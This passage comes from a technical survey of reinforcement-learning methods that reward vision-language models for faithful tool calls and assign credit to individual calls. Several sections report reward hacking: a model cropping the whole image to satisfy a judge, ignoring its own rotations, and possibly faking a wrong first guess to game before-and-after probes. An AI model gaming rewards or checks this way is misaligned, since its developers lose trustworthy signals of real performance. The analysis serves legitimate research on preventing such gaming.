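Accuracy is a coarse measure because a crop can make a model more confident without changing its answer. Wang, Peng and colleagues therefore interrupt the rollout and read the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. Let $g$ be the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one. They measure it after the real crop and again after a wrong crop, with everything before the crop unchanged. The difference is the visual evidence gain of call $i$:

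$$\text{VEG}_i=g_i^{\text{real}}-g_i^{\text{wrong}}.$$

For DeepEyes on V*, $g$ rises by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a wrong one. The crop's content accounts for only the difference, 0.053, so about 87% of the rise occurs regardless of what the crop shows. DeepEyes usually answers right after its one call, and reaching that point may be enough to make it commit to an answer.

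For Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, $g$ rises by 0.200 after a real crop and by 0.001 after a wrong one. However, the model makes 64% of its calls when it is already sure ($g$ above 0.95), and these crops have almost no effect. On the remaining calls, when it is less sure, $g$ rises by 0.55 on average.

Wang, Peng and colleagues also counted the rollouts in which the model was unsure at first, at least one crop helped, and the model stopped calling the tool once it was confident. These made up 8% of DeepEyes's rollouts on V*, 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 45% of Mini-o3's. The researchers suspect that outcome rewards cause the other patterns, but testing this would require training runs that differ only in the reward.

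### Rewarding relevant crops

Hou and colleagues trained CodeV with a second model as a judge of its tool use. For a rollout with $n$ calls, the reward is

$$R=\lambda_{\text{acc}}\,r_{\text{acc}}+\lambda_{\text{tool}}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}r_t,$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ scores the answer, $r_t$ is the judge's score for call $t$, and $\lambda_{\text{tool}}$ is smaller than $\lambda_{\text{acc}}$. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the question and the image that the code produced. It does not receive the model's reasoning or code, because judging those proved unreliable and expensive in early experiments. This also means that persuasive reasoning cannot sway the verdict.

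The judge's instructions set $r_t$ to 1 if the image clearly shows at least one object from the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. Obvious misuse, such as repeated crops that change nothing, gets a negative score. On tasks that need no visual search, $r_t$ stays near zero unless the model misuses the tool.

An irrelevant crop therefore still gets a quarter of the full score, presumably more than making no call. Averaging also reduces the reward for recovering from a mistake. A miss followed by a good crop scores $(0.25+1)/2=0.625$, while a single good crop scores 1.

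CodeV matches DeepEyes's accuracy on V*, and about 80% of its correct answers come with a relevant crop, compared with 57% for DeepEyes. Hou and colleagues also varied the reward while keeping the same cold start.

| Reward | Perception tests | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.5 | 51.2 |
| With GPT-5-nano as judge | 68.7 | 52.4 |
| With Qwen2.5-VL-32B as judge (CodeV) | 69.7 | 54.2 |

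The model rewarded only for its answers drifted toward reasoning in text, so the comparison is between a model that had largely stopped cropping and models that still cropped. Hou and colleagues could have isolated the value of the judge's verdict with a run that gave the same bonus for every crop, relevant or not, but they did not include one.

### Rewarding crops that are enough on their own

Liu and colleagues set a higher standard, in which a separate model must be able to answer the question from the crops alone. Their reward is

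$$R=r_{\text{acc}}+r_{\text{format}}+0.5\,r_s\,r_m,\qquad r_m=\frac{\text{average image tokens in the group}}{\text{image tokens in this rollout}}.$$

The sufficiency score $r_s$ is 1 if Qwen2.5-VL-72B answers correctly from the crops and 0 otherwise. The factor $r_m$ is larger for smaller crops and is limited to between 0 and 2. If a sufficient crop uses 400 tokens and the group's average is 600, the bonus is $0.5\times1.5=0.75$. If the crop uses 1,200 tokens instead, the bonus is 0.25.

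Without $r_m$, the model satisfied the judge by selecting the entire picture as its crop, and it did this twice on nearly every question.

With both factors, GPT-4o judged the crops sufficient for 76% of V* questions. The figure was 29% after training from the same starting point with rewards only for the answer and format, and 8% with Pixel Reasoner's curiosity bonus. V* accuracy reached 91.1%, compared with 85.9% for Pixel Reasoner, but gains on HR-Bench were less than 1.5 points. Across all models and tests, Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between faithfulness and accuracy.

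The answers' dependence on the crops improved much less than the crops' relevance. Replacing the trained model's crops with wrong ones lowered V* accuracy by 3.7 points, or seven questions, compared with 1.6 points for Pixel Reasoner. On HR-Bench the drops were 0.6 and 1.7 points, neither significant. The model had learned to produce crops that would support the answer, but it could still usually answer without them.

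### A model that judges its own crops

FaithEyes, the model that Wang, Xing and colleagues trained, evaluates its own crops without an outside judge. After each tool call, it receives a separate prompt with only the question and the processed image, decides whether the image is helpful, and gives a short reason. If the verdict is "helpful", the image and the verdict both go back into the main rollout. Otherwise the program discards the image and returns only the verdict, so the model can try again or rely on the original image.

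The verdicts also set the tool bonus:

$$R=r_{\text{acc}}+0.2\,r_{\text{format}}+0.2\,r_{\text{cons}}+0.2\,r_{\text{tool}},\qquad r_{\text{tool}}=1-\frac{n_{\text{fail}}+n_{\text{unhelpful}}}{n_{\text{tool}}}.$$

Here $n_{\text{tool}}$ counts all calls, $n_{\text{fail}}$ those that failed to run or returned nothing, and $n_{\text{unhelpful}}$ those that returned an unhelpful image. The format and consistency terms are each 0 or −1, and consistency means that the answer follows from the reasoning. A right answer earns 1.2 with one helpful crop, 1.0 with one unhelpful crop, and 1.1 with a miss followed by a helpful crop.

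This bonus, unlike the one in DeepEyes, does not require a correct answer. When Wang, Xing and colleagues added that condition, the share of failed tool calls rose sharply twice, peaking at about 18%, and the model then almost stopped using tools. They explain that a conditional bonus does not reward working code on questions the model can't yet answer. DeepEyes kept cropping under a conditional bonus, but it only had to write four coordinates rather than code.

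The table shows what each use of the verdict contributed. Relevance here is the share of correct rollouts with processed images in which Qwen3-VL-235B judged at least one image helpful. For a fair comparison, the program kept the images the model had judged unhelpful.

| Training | Perception accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | Relevance, V* | Relevance, HR-Bench 4K | Relevance, HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
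| FaithEyes | 79.4 | 51.3 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 53.1 |
| No verdict in the rollout | 77.8 | 49.5 | 78.8 | 57.0 | 15.7 |
| Bonus not scaled by verdicts | 78.1 | 50.2 | 75.5 | 40.8 | 9.8 |
| Neither | 76.1 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 33.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B as judge | 79.7 | 51.2 | 88.3 | 78.6 | 56.2 |

The effect on relevance is large, especially at 8K, where relevance rises from under 5% to over 50%. The accuracy gains are about three points. Some of that improvement may come from a second reading of the crop, because the reason given with the judge's verdict can contain the answer. For example, the judge's instructions include a sample reason that mentions a clearly visible white shirt, when the question asks for the shirt's colour.

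The extra judging did not increase the model's total token use, because discarding useless images saved more tokens than the judging used. FaithEyes used about 14,300 tokens per question on HR-Bench 8K, including the judging, compared with 16,500 for DeepEyes and 31,100 for CodeV.

### What a judge of crops can miss

A judge can make mistakes that training then exploits, as with the unreliable checkers described earlier. The labels used to train FaithEyes to judge were rough. Wang, Xing and colleagues took existing traces and labelled the call in each one-call trace as helpful. In two-call traces, they labelled the first call unhelpful and the second helpful. Qwen3-VL-235B then wrote reasons to fit these labels.

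The model being trained produces both the crops and the verdicts, so the verdicts could also become more lenient during training. The high relevance scores from a separate judge with a different prompt make severe drift unlikely, although that judge was the same model that had written the training reasons. When Wang, Xing and colleagues raised the bonus weight above 0.2, accuracy fell. They suggest that the model had begun to sacrifice correct answers to produce crops that received favorable verdicts.

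A model can also satisfy a judge by making very large crops. In a rollout that Hou and colleagues list as unfaithful, the model had to say where a person stood in relation to a recycling bin. Its first crop missed the bin, so it cropped again and kept 73% of the picture. The second crop contained both the person and the bin but barely enlarged them.

Even an accurate verdict on a crop doesn't show whether the model used it. Wang, Xing and colleagues measured how strongly the answer's tokens attended to each part of the input. On V*, adding the verdict raised attention to helpful images by about 8%, but the question and the reasoning text still received over ten times as much. They caution that attention is only correlated with reliance.

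Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, try to reward the use of evidence directly. Before the main training, a teacher model lists the evidence that each question requires and the tool that should find it. During training, a judge checks whether each call targets an item on the list and whether the model states the information in its next piece of reasoning. Calls that target nothing on the list, or repeat an earlier goal, lower the reward. Their 8B model averages 70.3% on seven tests of search and visual detail, compared with 68.3% for SenseNova-MARS, another 8B model with the same tools. The reward discourages the model from leaving a result unmentioned, but if the evidence is visible in the original picture, the model can state it without having read the crop.

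Finally, a faithful call can be unnecessary. If a rollout without calls gets no tool bonus, FaithEyes, like DeepEyes, still favours rollouts that cropped when every answer to a question is right. Wang, Xing and colleagues reduced this problem by filtering the data before reinforcement learning, removing questions that the model answered directly and correctly in all eight attempts. The filter does not adapt as the model improves, so training can later reward crops on questions that the model has learned to answer without them.

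## Can each tool call be given its own credit?

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a ferry and asked when the company that runs it was founded. In one rollout, it searches the web for the company and finds the year, then crops the photograph to a patch of sea, and then gives the right answer. If four of the eight rollouts on this question are right, GRPO gives every token in this one an advantage of +1.00, so the crop, which didn't help, gets as much credit as the search.

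In another rollout the model makes the same search and gets the same page, but copies the year the ship was launched. Now the search gets −1.00. *TAPO* (Dong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which two rollouts make identical calls but only one ends in the right answer.

Credit assignment means working out which steps of a rollout deserve its reward. CodeV and FaithEyes address part of this problem by using judges to score what each call returned, and AXPO does so by retrying failed calls. A full solution would measure the value of each call and apply it to that call's tokens. Several of the methods below measure the value of each call but add it to the reward for the whole rollout.

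### How much harm does shared credit do?

GRPO can learn from shared credit given enough rollouts. Rollouts with a useful search are right more often than rollouts without it, so the search has a positive advantage on average. A crop that makes no difference has an average advantage of about zero. But in a group of only eight rollouts, a useless crop can easily appear in the successful ones by chance.

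*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), a study of text-only models, describes a problem that doesn't average out so neatly. Models often retry after a failed call, so wrong rollouts tend to contain more calls. Suppose five of eight rollouts are right after one call each, and three are wrong after three calls each, and every call is 40 tokens long. The right rollouts have an advantage of +0.77 and the wrong ones −1.29. Summed over all the tool-call tokens, this gives

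$$200\times0.77-360\times1.29\approx-310.$$

The total credit for tool calls is negative even though most rollouts are right. It includes retries that worked but came before a mistake. Averaging the loss over all tokens lowers the total further, because longer rollouts then count for more. In the experiments, this length weighting turned the total from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

A negative total does not necessarily make calls rarer, because the alternatives at the same point may get negative credit too. In the training run the paper examines most closely, the model kept calling tools at about the same rate, but a falling share of its code ran successfully.

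Part of the proposed remedy adds the same amount to the advantage of every tool-call token in a group, so that their total rises to zero. In the example that amount is 0.55, so calls in correct rollouts get +1.33 and calls in wrong ones get −0.74. This removes the overall pressure against calls but doesn't identify which calls were good. The full method also compares rollouts with and without tools, and trains the model to imitate its own earlier calls from successful rollouts. It raised average accuracy on six reasoning tests by 4.6 points for a 1.5B model and 3.6 points for a 3B model.

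### Asking for an answer before and after the call

A direct way to value a call is to check whether it changed the answer. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, interrupt each rollout that uses code at two points. Just before the call, they cut off the reasoning and make the model give a short answer, $a_1$. After the model has seen the result and reasoned about it, they do the same again and get $a_2$. These extra answers are called probes. The usual answer checker scores each of them +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if there is no readable answer, and the value of the call is

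$$\Delta=r(a_2)-r(a_1).$$

A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one scores $1-(-1)=+2$, and a call that turns a right answer into a wrong one scores −2. A call that doesn't change whether the answer is right scores 0.

TACO normalises these differences within the group, as GRPO does with rewards, and gives the result a weight of 0.15. It also restricts where the ordinary advantage for the final answer applies:

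- If the call helped, the advantage applies to the whole rollout.
- If the call made no difference, it applies only to the reasoning before the call.
- If the call did harm, it applies only to the call and what follows. TACO then switches off the weighted difference, to avoid penalising the call twice.

The table works this out for eight rollouts with one call each, five of which end in a right answer.

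| Effect of the call | Rollouts | $\Delta$ | GRPO, every token | TACO, reasoning before the call | TACO, call and what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 2 | +2 | +0.77 | +0.99 | +0.99 |
| Right both times | 3 | 0 | +0.77 | +0.74 | −0.03 |
| Wrong both times | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | −1.32 | −0.03 |
| Right to wrong | 1 | −2 | −1.29 | 0 | −1.29 |

The differences have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1.20, so a helpful call gets $0.15\times(2-0.25)/1.20=+0.22$ on top of +0.77. Redundant calls get almost no credit, and calls that failed on a hard question get almost no blame. But the reasoning before a failed call, which includes the decision to call the tool, still gets −1.32.

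These values follow the formula in the paper. The pseudocode in its appendix instead always applies the answer's advantage to the text after the call, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose between the two.

TACO needs no judge and no labels beyond the correct answers, and its probes add only two short answers per rollout. But when a rollout contains several calls, the second probe comes after the last call, so the search and the crop in the ferry example would still share a single score. Feng and colleagues report that nearly all the rollouts in their experiments had one call.

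The trained 7B model averages 68.1% on twelve tests, compared with 63.7% for PyVision-RL, the best earlier 7B model tested. It also answers V* questions faster, in 2.3 seconds each compared with 3.6. The two models differ in their training data as well as in how they assign credit, and the benchmark tables don't include a version of the model trained with plain GRPO.

### Can a model game the probes?

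If the reward were the sum of the two probe scores, a model that first looks and then answers correctly would get $-1+1=0$, while a model that states the right answer before the call would get $1+1=2$. The probe cuts off the reasoning and asks for an answer, so if the reasoning already contains "it must be blue", the model copies that. Training would therefore reward the model for committing to an answer early, whether or not the tool helped.

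Taking the difference between the two probes' scores removes this incentive. An early conclusion appears in the context of both probes, so it raises both scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged. Feng and colleagues prove this for any change that shifts both scores equally.

They also trained a model on the sum. It averaged 67.5% on five tests, compared with 72.0% for the full method. Its training accuracy rose fastest at first, then levelled off below that of plain GRPO. They attribute this to inflated probes, but the curve is only indirect evidence, because it shows the reward for the final answer, which stating the answer early does not inflate. Since the sum did worse than plain GRPO, the 4.5-point gap between the sum and the full method probably overstates what the difference reward adds to plain GRPO.

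The proof does not cover the opposite trick of lowering the first score. If a model writes "it looks green, but I will check", crops the image and then answers "blue", it gets the full +2 even if it could have recognised the blue from the start. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training slightly favours a wrong first guess that the model later corrects. In the table above, the reasoning before the call gets +0.99 when it leads to such a guess, and only +0.74 when it leads to the right answer at once.

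Feng and colleagues partly justify the reward with a reward-shaping theorem, which shows that extra rewards for progress can leave the best policy unchanged. But the theorem assumes that the reward counts every change in the score from the start of the rollout to its end, while TACO counts only the change across the call. This part of the reward therefore doesn't penalize a model for reaching the call with a worse answer. If the model learned to exploit this, accuracy at the first probe would fall while final accuracy held steady. The published training curves show final accuracy, response length and the randomness of the model's output, but not accuracy at the first probe.

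### Would a random crop have done as well?

The difference between the probes reflects everything that happened between them, including the extra reasoning. DeepEyes becomes almost as confident after a wrong crop as after the right one, and TACO would give the wrong crop full credit if the answer improved.

Peng and colleagues separate the two effects with a method they call CounterCredit. For each crop they measure the probability that the model assigns to the right option in three situations: if it has to answer at once, if it receives the real crop, and if it receives a random patch of the same size from the same picture. They average the last over three patches. The decision value $D$ is the gain over answering at once, the evidence value $E$ is the gain over random patches, and the credit is the smaller of the two. These are invented examples:

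| Situation | Answer now | Random patch | Real crop | $D$ | $E$ | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crop supplies the answer | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Any patch would have helped | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The model already knew | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

A crop earns a bonus if the final answer is right and its credit exceeds a small margin. Any call that doesn't earn the bonus lowers the reward by 0.05. With at most six calls, the penalties can't total more than 0.3, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, only 10% to 12% of the model's crops met both conditions.

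CounterCredit also keeps small penalties small, because it divides only the answer reward by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers are right, one more useless call still adds a penalty of exactly 0.05.

It shares a weakness with TACO, since a crop looks more valuable when the model writes vaguer reasoning before it. It also sums the bonuses and penalties over the whole rollout, so the tokens for a useful crop and a useless one in the same rollout get the same advantage, even though the crops are scored differently.

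Even so, CounterCredit scored 6.3 to 9.4 points higher on V* and the two HR-Bench benchmarks than GRPO with an outcome reward, given the same cold start, questions and budget. The number of calls was almost the same, at 1.78 per question against 1.84, so the gain did not come from calling the tool more often. Crops that failed at least one of the tests fell to between 31% and 36% of the total. This drop is less independent evidence, because training rewarded the model on the same two quantities.

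The method works only for crops, because a random patch is a natural substitute for a crop, but a web search has no obvious substitute.

### Borrowing credit from successful rollouts

TAPO, the method of Dong, Yue and colleagues, deals with the second ferry rollout, in which a good search came before a wrong answer. (Hou and colleagues use the same abbreviation for the training method behind CodeV, which is unrelated.) It compares each call in a failed rollout with the calls in successful rollouts on the same question. If a similar call appears there, TAPO reduces the penalty on the failed one:

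$$A_{\text{new}}=\min\big(A_{\text{failed}}+\beta\cdot\text{similarity}\cdot\text{coverage}\cdot A_{\text{success}},\;0\big).$$

Similarity is the overlap between two crop boxes or the words shared by two search queries. Coverage is the share of successful rollouts that made such a call. The limit of 0 prevents any call in a failed rollout from getting positive credit.

Suppose three of eight rollouts are right, and a failed rollout contains a query that is 90% similar to queries in two of the three successes. With $\beta=0.25$, the correction is $0.25\times0.9\times\tfrac23\times1.29=0.19$, which raises the query's advantage from −0.77 to −0.58. The rest of the rollout keeps its advantage of −0.77.

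Dong, Yue and colleagues found that, at a similarity threshold of about 0.5, more than half of the calls in failed rollouts matched a call in a successful one. But the image search tool takes no arguments, so any two image searches on the same question count as identical, which raises this figure.

The TAPO paper describes the penalty in failed rollouts as a biased estimate of a call's value, because it ignores the rollouts in which the same call led to success. But GRPO already gives the call positive credit in those rollouts. If all eight rollouts begin with the same image search and three succeed, the search gets a total of $3\times1.29-5\times0.77\approx0$, which is reasonable because the search doesn't explain why some rollouts succeeded and others failed. TAPO reduces only the penalties, and with $\beta=0.25$ the total becomes +1.6. It therefore works partly as a bonus for calls that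 successful rollouts tend to contain. It also doesn't change the credit in successful rollouts, so the crop of the sea keeps its credit.

The correction applies to some tools more often than others. A crop or a text search qualifies only if similarity times coverage is at least 0.5, but typical values were 0.05 to 0.15 for crops and 0.15 to 0.35 for text searches. An image search qualifies if every successful rollout made one, which was common. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping image search in use. This fits the training curves, in which the number of calls declined under plain GRPO but not under TAPO.

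TAPO takes under a second per training step, or 0.06% of the total time, and needs no extra model, labels or rollouts. Dong, Yue and colleagues added it to GRPO and to two related algorithms, GSPO and SAPO, and used the same data to train a 4B model each time. The table shows average accuracy on seven search tests.

| Algorithm | Without TAPO | With TAPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.3 | 59.6 |
| GSPO | 58.5 | 61.3 |
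| SAPO | 57.8 | 60.5 |

Removing coverage from the formula, by setting $\beta$ to 1, lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 55.0%, below plain GRPO. A match with a single lucky rollout is evidently a poor sign that a call was useful.

### Listing the evidence in advance

In NTEP, a method from Long and colleagues, a teacher model lists the evidence each question needs, so the method can identify a good search even if no rollout reaches the right answer. The teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, makes these lists from rollouts of the model being trained. It removes unnecessary steps from successful rollouts and adds missing steps to failed ones. The 38% of lists that came from failed rollouts are more likely to contain errors because the teacher has to work out the missing steps itself.

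A judge awards 0.3 for the first call aimed at an item on the list, and another 0.7 if the model then states the required information. A call not aimed at any item on the list lowers the total by 0.3, and a repeated attempt at the same item lowers it by 0.1. The program divides this total by the number of items and then halves it.

In the ferry example the list has one item, the year the company was founded. If a right answer earns 1 and the format reward is the same throughout, the rollouts rank sensibly:

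| Rollout | Process reward | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Useful search, right answer | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Useful search, useless crop, right answer | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| Useful search, evidence stated, wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No call, wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

But GRPO receives only the totals, so the search and the crop in the second rollout still get the same advantage, which will usually be positive. The model can learn to avoid the crop only by comparison with rollouts that didn't use it.

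Retrying can still be worthwhile despite the penalties. A second search for the same item incurs a 0.1 penalty and receives a reward of 0.7 if it succeeds, so before scaling, its expected net reward is positive whenever its chance of success is above one in seven.

Rewarding the aim of each call without checking its result led to worse answers. In one run, Long and colleagues removed both the reward for stating the evidence and the penalty for repeats. The model made 5.4 calls per question and averaged 34.6% on the search tests, compared with 59.4% for the full method. In one example, its first search returned the release date of a video game, but it searched eight more times before giving the correct date. Late in training, the reward for tool use rose while the answers got worse.

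The model trained with the full method made 1.55 tool calls per question, while a model rewarded only for its answers made 3.11. Their average accuracy was nearly the same, at 69.7% and 69.6%. This suggests that the evidence lists mainly reduced the number of calls, although the full-method model also trained on about twice as many questions (7,774 versus 3,859).

NTEP takes a lot of work to prepare and run because a strong teacher has to write a list for every question and a judge has to check every call. People could also disagree about which evidence a question needs. In a blind check of 100 of the judge's decisions on answers and tool use, human reviewers agreed with 97.

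### Training the calls before the answers

ToolsRL, a two-stage method from Dong, Sahin and colleagues, trains the model on tool calls alone before it rewards answers, so it doesn't have to estimate how much each call contributed to the answer.

The first stage requires labels for correct tool calls, but not complete traces. For zooming, the labels are boxes around the relevant objects, which some datasets already provide. For rotation, a program turns an image and records how to undo it. For drawing on charts, the researchers generate the charts, so they know where each line or point belongs.

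The reward for a zoom compares the model's box with the labelled one:

$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+0.1\,FP+FN}.$$

$TP$ is the area of the target inside the box, $FP$ is the rest of the box's area, and $FN$ is the area of the target outside the box. Missed target area is weighted ten times as heavily as the same area of extra background. For a target 100 pixels square, a box 200 pixels square around it scores 0.87, and a tight box around half the target scores 0.67. Selecting the whole of a picture 1,000 pixels square scores only 0.17, so the model can't get a high reward by leaving the picture uncropped.

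The model also has to identify which of its calls found the target. Half of the tool reward comes from the best call in the rollout and half from the call the model identifies. The reward does not penalise useless calls, which encourages exploration, but the model must identify the best call to earn the full tool reward. As in NTEP, the reward applies to the whole rollout.

| Training | Rotated documents | Shrunk infographics | V*, one object | HR-Bench 4K, several objects | TableVQA |
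|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 50.9 | 78.2 | 56.9 | 66.2 |
| Answers only | 62.6 | 60.2 | 93.0 | 57.9 | 70.6 |
| Tools and answers together | 58.1 | 55.7 | 90.2 | 53.4 | 70.5 |
| Tools first, then answers | 77.3 | 71.0 | 95.6 | 60.6 | 70.2 |

The order matters a great deal, since combining the same kinds of reward in a single stage did worse than rewarding answers alone. Dong, Sahin and colleagues report that models trained this way often reverted to reasoning in text. The separate stages helped most with rotated documents and shrunk infographics, and hardly at all with tables. Each stage lasted 200 steps, so if the single-stage runs also stopped at 200, some of the improvement could come from longer training.

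Even in the tool stage, the model found a shortcut when the researchers mixed upright pages with the rotated ones: it often named the original image as the correct one and ignored its own rotations. Training this stage only on altered images raised the score on rotated documents from 67.1 to 79.4 and cut the number of calls from 7.0 to 4.3.

### Which part of the prompt led to the call?

Small models often choose the wrong tool and still answer correctly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IAPO*, tested this with the chart tools from VTool-R1, which mark either rows or columns, on 256 charts where only one kind of tool makes sense. After 100 steps of GRPO, a 3B model still chose the wrong kind 30 times, while a trained 7B model did so four times.

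Their method compares the reasons for the call instead of its effects. It divides the prompt into parts, such as the question, the image and the description of each tool, and estimates how strongly each part influenced the call. It multiplies each input token's embedding (the vector that represents it in the model) by the gradient of the call's log-probability, takes the size of the result, and adds up the sizes within each part. Yang and colleagues call this an integrated gradients score, although the usual method averages gradients along a path and theirs uses a single point.

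The trained 7B model serves as the teacher. The reward for the 3B student is

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student}),$$

where the last factor measures how far the student's shares of influence are from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's influence is 60% from the column tools, 10% from the row tools and 30% from the question, and the student's is 40%, 30% and 30%. The divergence is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.4)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.3)\approx0.13$, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the penalty is only 0.013. In a group with both right and wrong answers, that hardly matters, but if all the answers are right, the penalty decides which rollouts become more likely.

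The penalty applies to every token in the rollout and does not depend on what the tool returned. A student could match the teacher's pattern of influence and still highlight a useless column.

Average accuracy on six chart and table tests rose from 52.9% with GRPO to 55.9%. Two other ways of rewarding calls, adapted from work on text models, scored lower. Using GPT-4o to judge each call gave 53.4%, and penalizing calls that failed to run gave 53.8%. The gain over GRPO ranged from 0.1 points on one table test to 7.6 on another, and some of the tests are small. The share of rollouts with a tool call also rose to nearly 100%, well above the rate under GRPO, so the improvement may not come only from choosing tools better. The method requires training the teacher first and computing gradients through both models for each call.

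### Which comparisons are fair?

The methods differ in what they need and in how precisely they direct the credit.

| Method | Extra requirements | Credit goes to | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | Two short probe answers per rollout | The call and the text around it, separately | Images, charts and mathematics, mostly one call |
| CounterCredit | Five short scorings per crop in correct rollouts | The whole rollout | Crops |
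| TAPO | Almost nothing | The matching call | Image search, text search and crops |
| NTEP | A teacher's list for each question, a judge for each call | The whole rollout | Search and crops |
| ToolsRL | Labels for correct tool use | The whole rollout | Zoom, rotation and drawing |
| IAPO | A trained teacher, gradients through both models | The whole rollout | Row and column tools, 3B model |

Two of the comparisons with GRPO come close to holding the model, data and compute equal. TAPO improved accuracy by 2.7 to 3.3 points, and it has the advantage of repeating its comparison with three algorithms and adding almost no computation. CounterCredit reports larger gains under a matched budget, but only on tests of a single tool. Neither establishes how much its results would vary if the same training were repeated with a different random seed.

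The other results are less certain. Long and colleagues gave the answer-only model about half as many questions, IAPO used an additional trained model, and ToolsRL used extra labels and possibly more steps. TACO's benchmark results do not separate its effect from that of its training data.

These studies also do not compare the methods with one another under the same conditions, and comparing their published scores would be misleading. DeepEyes scores 85.6% on V* in the table by Feng and colleagues but 71.2% in the one by Long and colleagues, who ran it with a common set of three tools instead of its own set-up. This 14-point gap for a single model is larger than any gain in average score over GRPO reported for CounterCredit, TAPO or IAPO.

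## What changes with long tasks, several tools and live screens?

Most of the experiments so far involve one or two tool calls and an answer that a program or a judge can compare with a reference. An agent that operates a computer may need to take dozens of steps and choose among many tools. Its result may be a saved form or an edited file rather than a written answer. GRPO still compares attempts at the same task, but each attempt is harder to score and takes much longer to collect.

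### Rollouts that run out of turns

Long rollouts take time and memory, so developers limit their length. *SenseNova-MARS* (Chng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allows ten turns, each consisting of some reasoning followed by a tool call or an answer. It also limits the whole rollout to 32,768 tokens, which four turns of the maximum length would use up. A rollout without a valid answer after ten turns counts as wrong.

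This rule penalises a promising unfinished search as much as a hopeless one. Suppose that two of eight rollouts on a hard visual search question answer correctly, two answer incorrectly, and four reach the limit while still searching. The two correct rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. On average, the finished rollouts get +0.58 and the unfinished ones −0.58. Training therefore favours stopping early, even if two more crops would have found the target.

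Lai, Li and colleagues designed Mini-o3 (September 2025) to avoid this. Their method, over-turn masking, sets the advantage of an unfinished rollout to zero, so the update makes it neither more nor less likely. They trained the model with a limit of six turns, and its accuracy on difficult visual search questions kept rising as they raised the limit to 32 in testing.

No training rollout was longer than six turns, so the model cannot have learned its longer searches directly from the reward. It probably learned them from the cold start, whose traces include long trial-and-error searches. Masking then kept reinforcement learning from removing this behavior.

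Masking also removes a reason to stop, because the model is not penalized for searching until the call limit. Such rollouts use computation but teach the model nothing. The lack of a penalty may partly explain why Mini-o3 so often searched until the limit when it received wrong crops, though Qwen3-VL often did the same.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, made the opposite choice for an agent that works on a desktop computer. Their reward for an attempt with $T$ steps is

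$$R=\pm1-0.05\,\frac{T}{50}-0.2\cdot\mathbf{1}[T\ge 50],$$

where the first term is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and 50 is the limit. An attempt that succeeds after 20 steps earns 0.98. One that fails after five steps earns −1.005, and one that fails at the limit earns −1.25.

Giving up early therefore scores slightly higher than failing at the limit. When some attempts succeed, this difference has little effect because success and failure are about two points apart. But if all eight attempts failed, GRPO would turn the small difference into a full-sized advantage for giving up. Fan and colleagues prevent this by removing groups in which all attempts failed or all succeeded.

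The better rule depends on what the model would have done with more steps. A model taking its sixth crop in a visual search may be close to the target, while a desktop agent at step 50 may well be clicking the same button again.

### Several tools in one rollout

SenseNova-MARS has three tools: text search, image search and a crop tool. A question about a small logo in a large photograph might require all three, because the model has to enlarge the logo, find out whose it is and then look up a fact about the company. The reward is 1 for a right answer plus 0.5 for correct formatting, both judged by GPT-4o.

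Chng and colleagues argue that such tasks make training unstable because questions in one batch differ in length, difficulty and the scale of their rewards. They start from GSPO, a relative of GRPO that compares the old and new probabilities of a whole response instead of each token. To keep long responses comparable with short ones, GSPO takes the geometric mean of the token ratios. Their version, BN-GSPO, normalises the advantages twice. It first compares each rollout with its group, as GRPO does, to get $\bar A$. It then normalises again over all the groups in the batch:

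$$\tilde A=\frac{\bar A-\text{mean}(\bar A\text{ over the batch})}{\text{std}(\bar A\text{ over the batch})}.$$

The second step does less than this description suggests. After the first step, every group with varied rewards already has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every group with equal rewards contains only zeros. If a share $f$ of the groups has varied rewards, the batch has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt f$, so

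$$\tilde A=\frac{\bar A}{\sqrt f}.$$

If only a quarter of the groups have varied rewards, every advantage doubles. The formula therefore makes the whole update stronger when few groups provide any information, without adjusting one question relative to another.

Chng and colleagues compared the algorithms on Qwen2.5-VL-7B without a cold start. The untrained model was tested with tools on MMSearch and without them on the other two tests.

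| Training | MMSearch | V* | HR-Bench 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 75.3 | 65.5 |
| GRPO | 50.9 | 67.5 | 61.4 |
| GSPO | 53.8 | 53.9 | 44.5 |
| BN-GSPO | 56.7 | 79.1 | 69.1 |

All three algorithms taught the model to search, but GRPO and GSPO left it worse at seeing small details than the untrained model answering directly. Only BN-GSPO improved both skills. The differences on V* are too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen, but it would be surprising if a simple rescaling caused a 25-point gap. One of the other runs may have gone wrong in a way that would not happen again if it were repeated.

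A cold start, in which the model imitated about 3,000 traces, made a larger difference to its V* score than the best algorithm did. The model scored 82.2% before any reinforcement learning. Chng and colleagues then varied the questions used in the second stage. Their own test, HR-MMSearch, has 305 questions about 4K images of events from 2025. Each question requires a web search and concerns something that fills less than 5% of the image.

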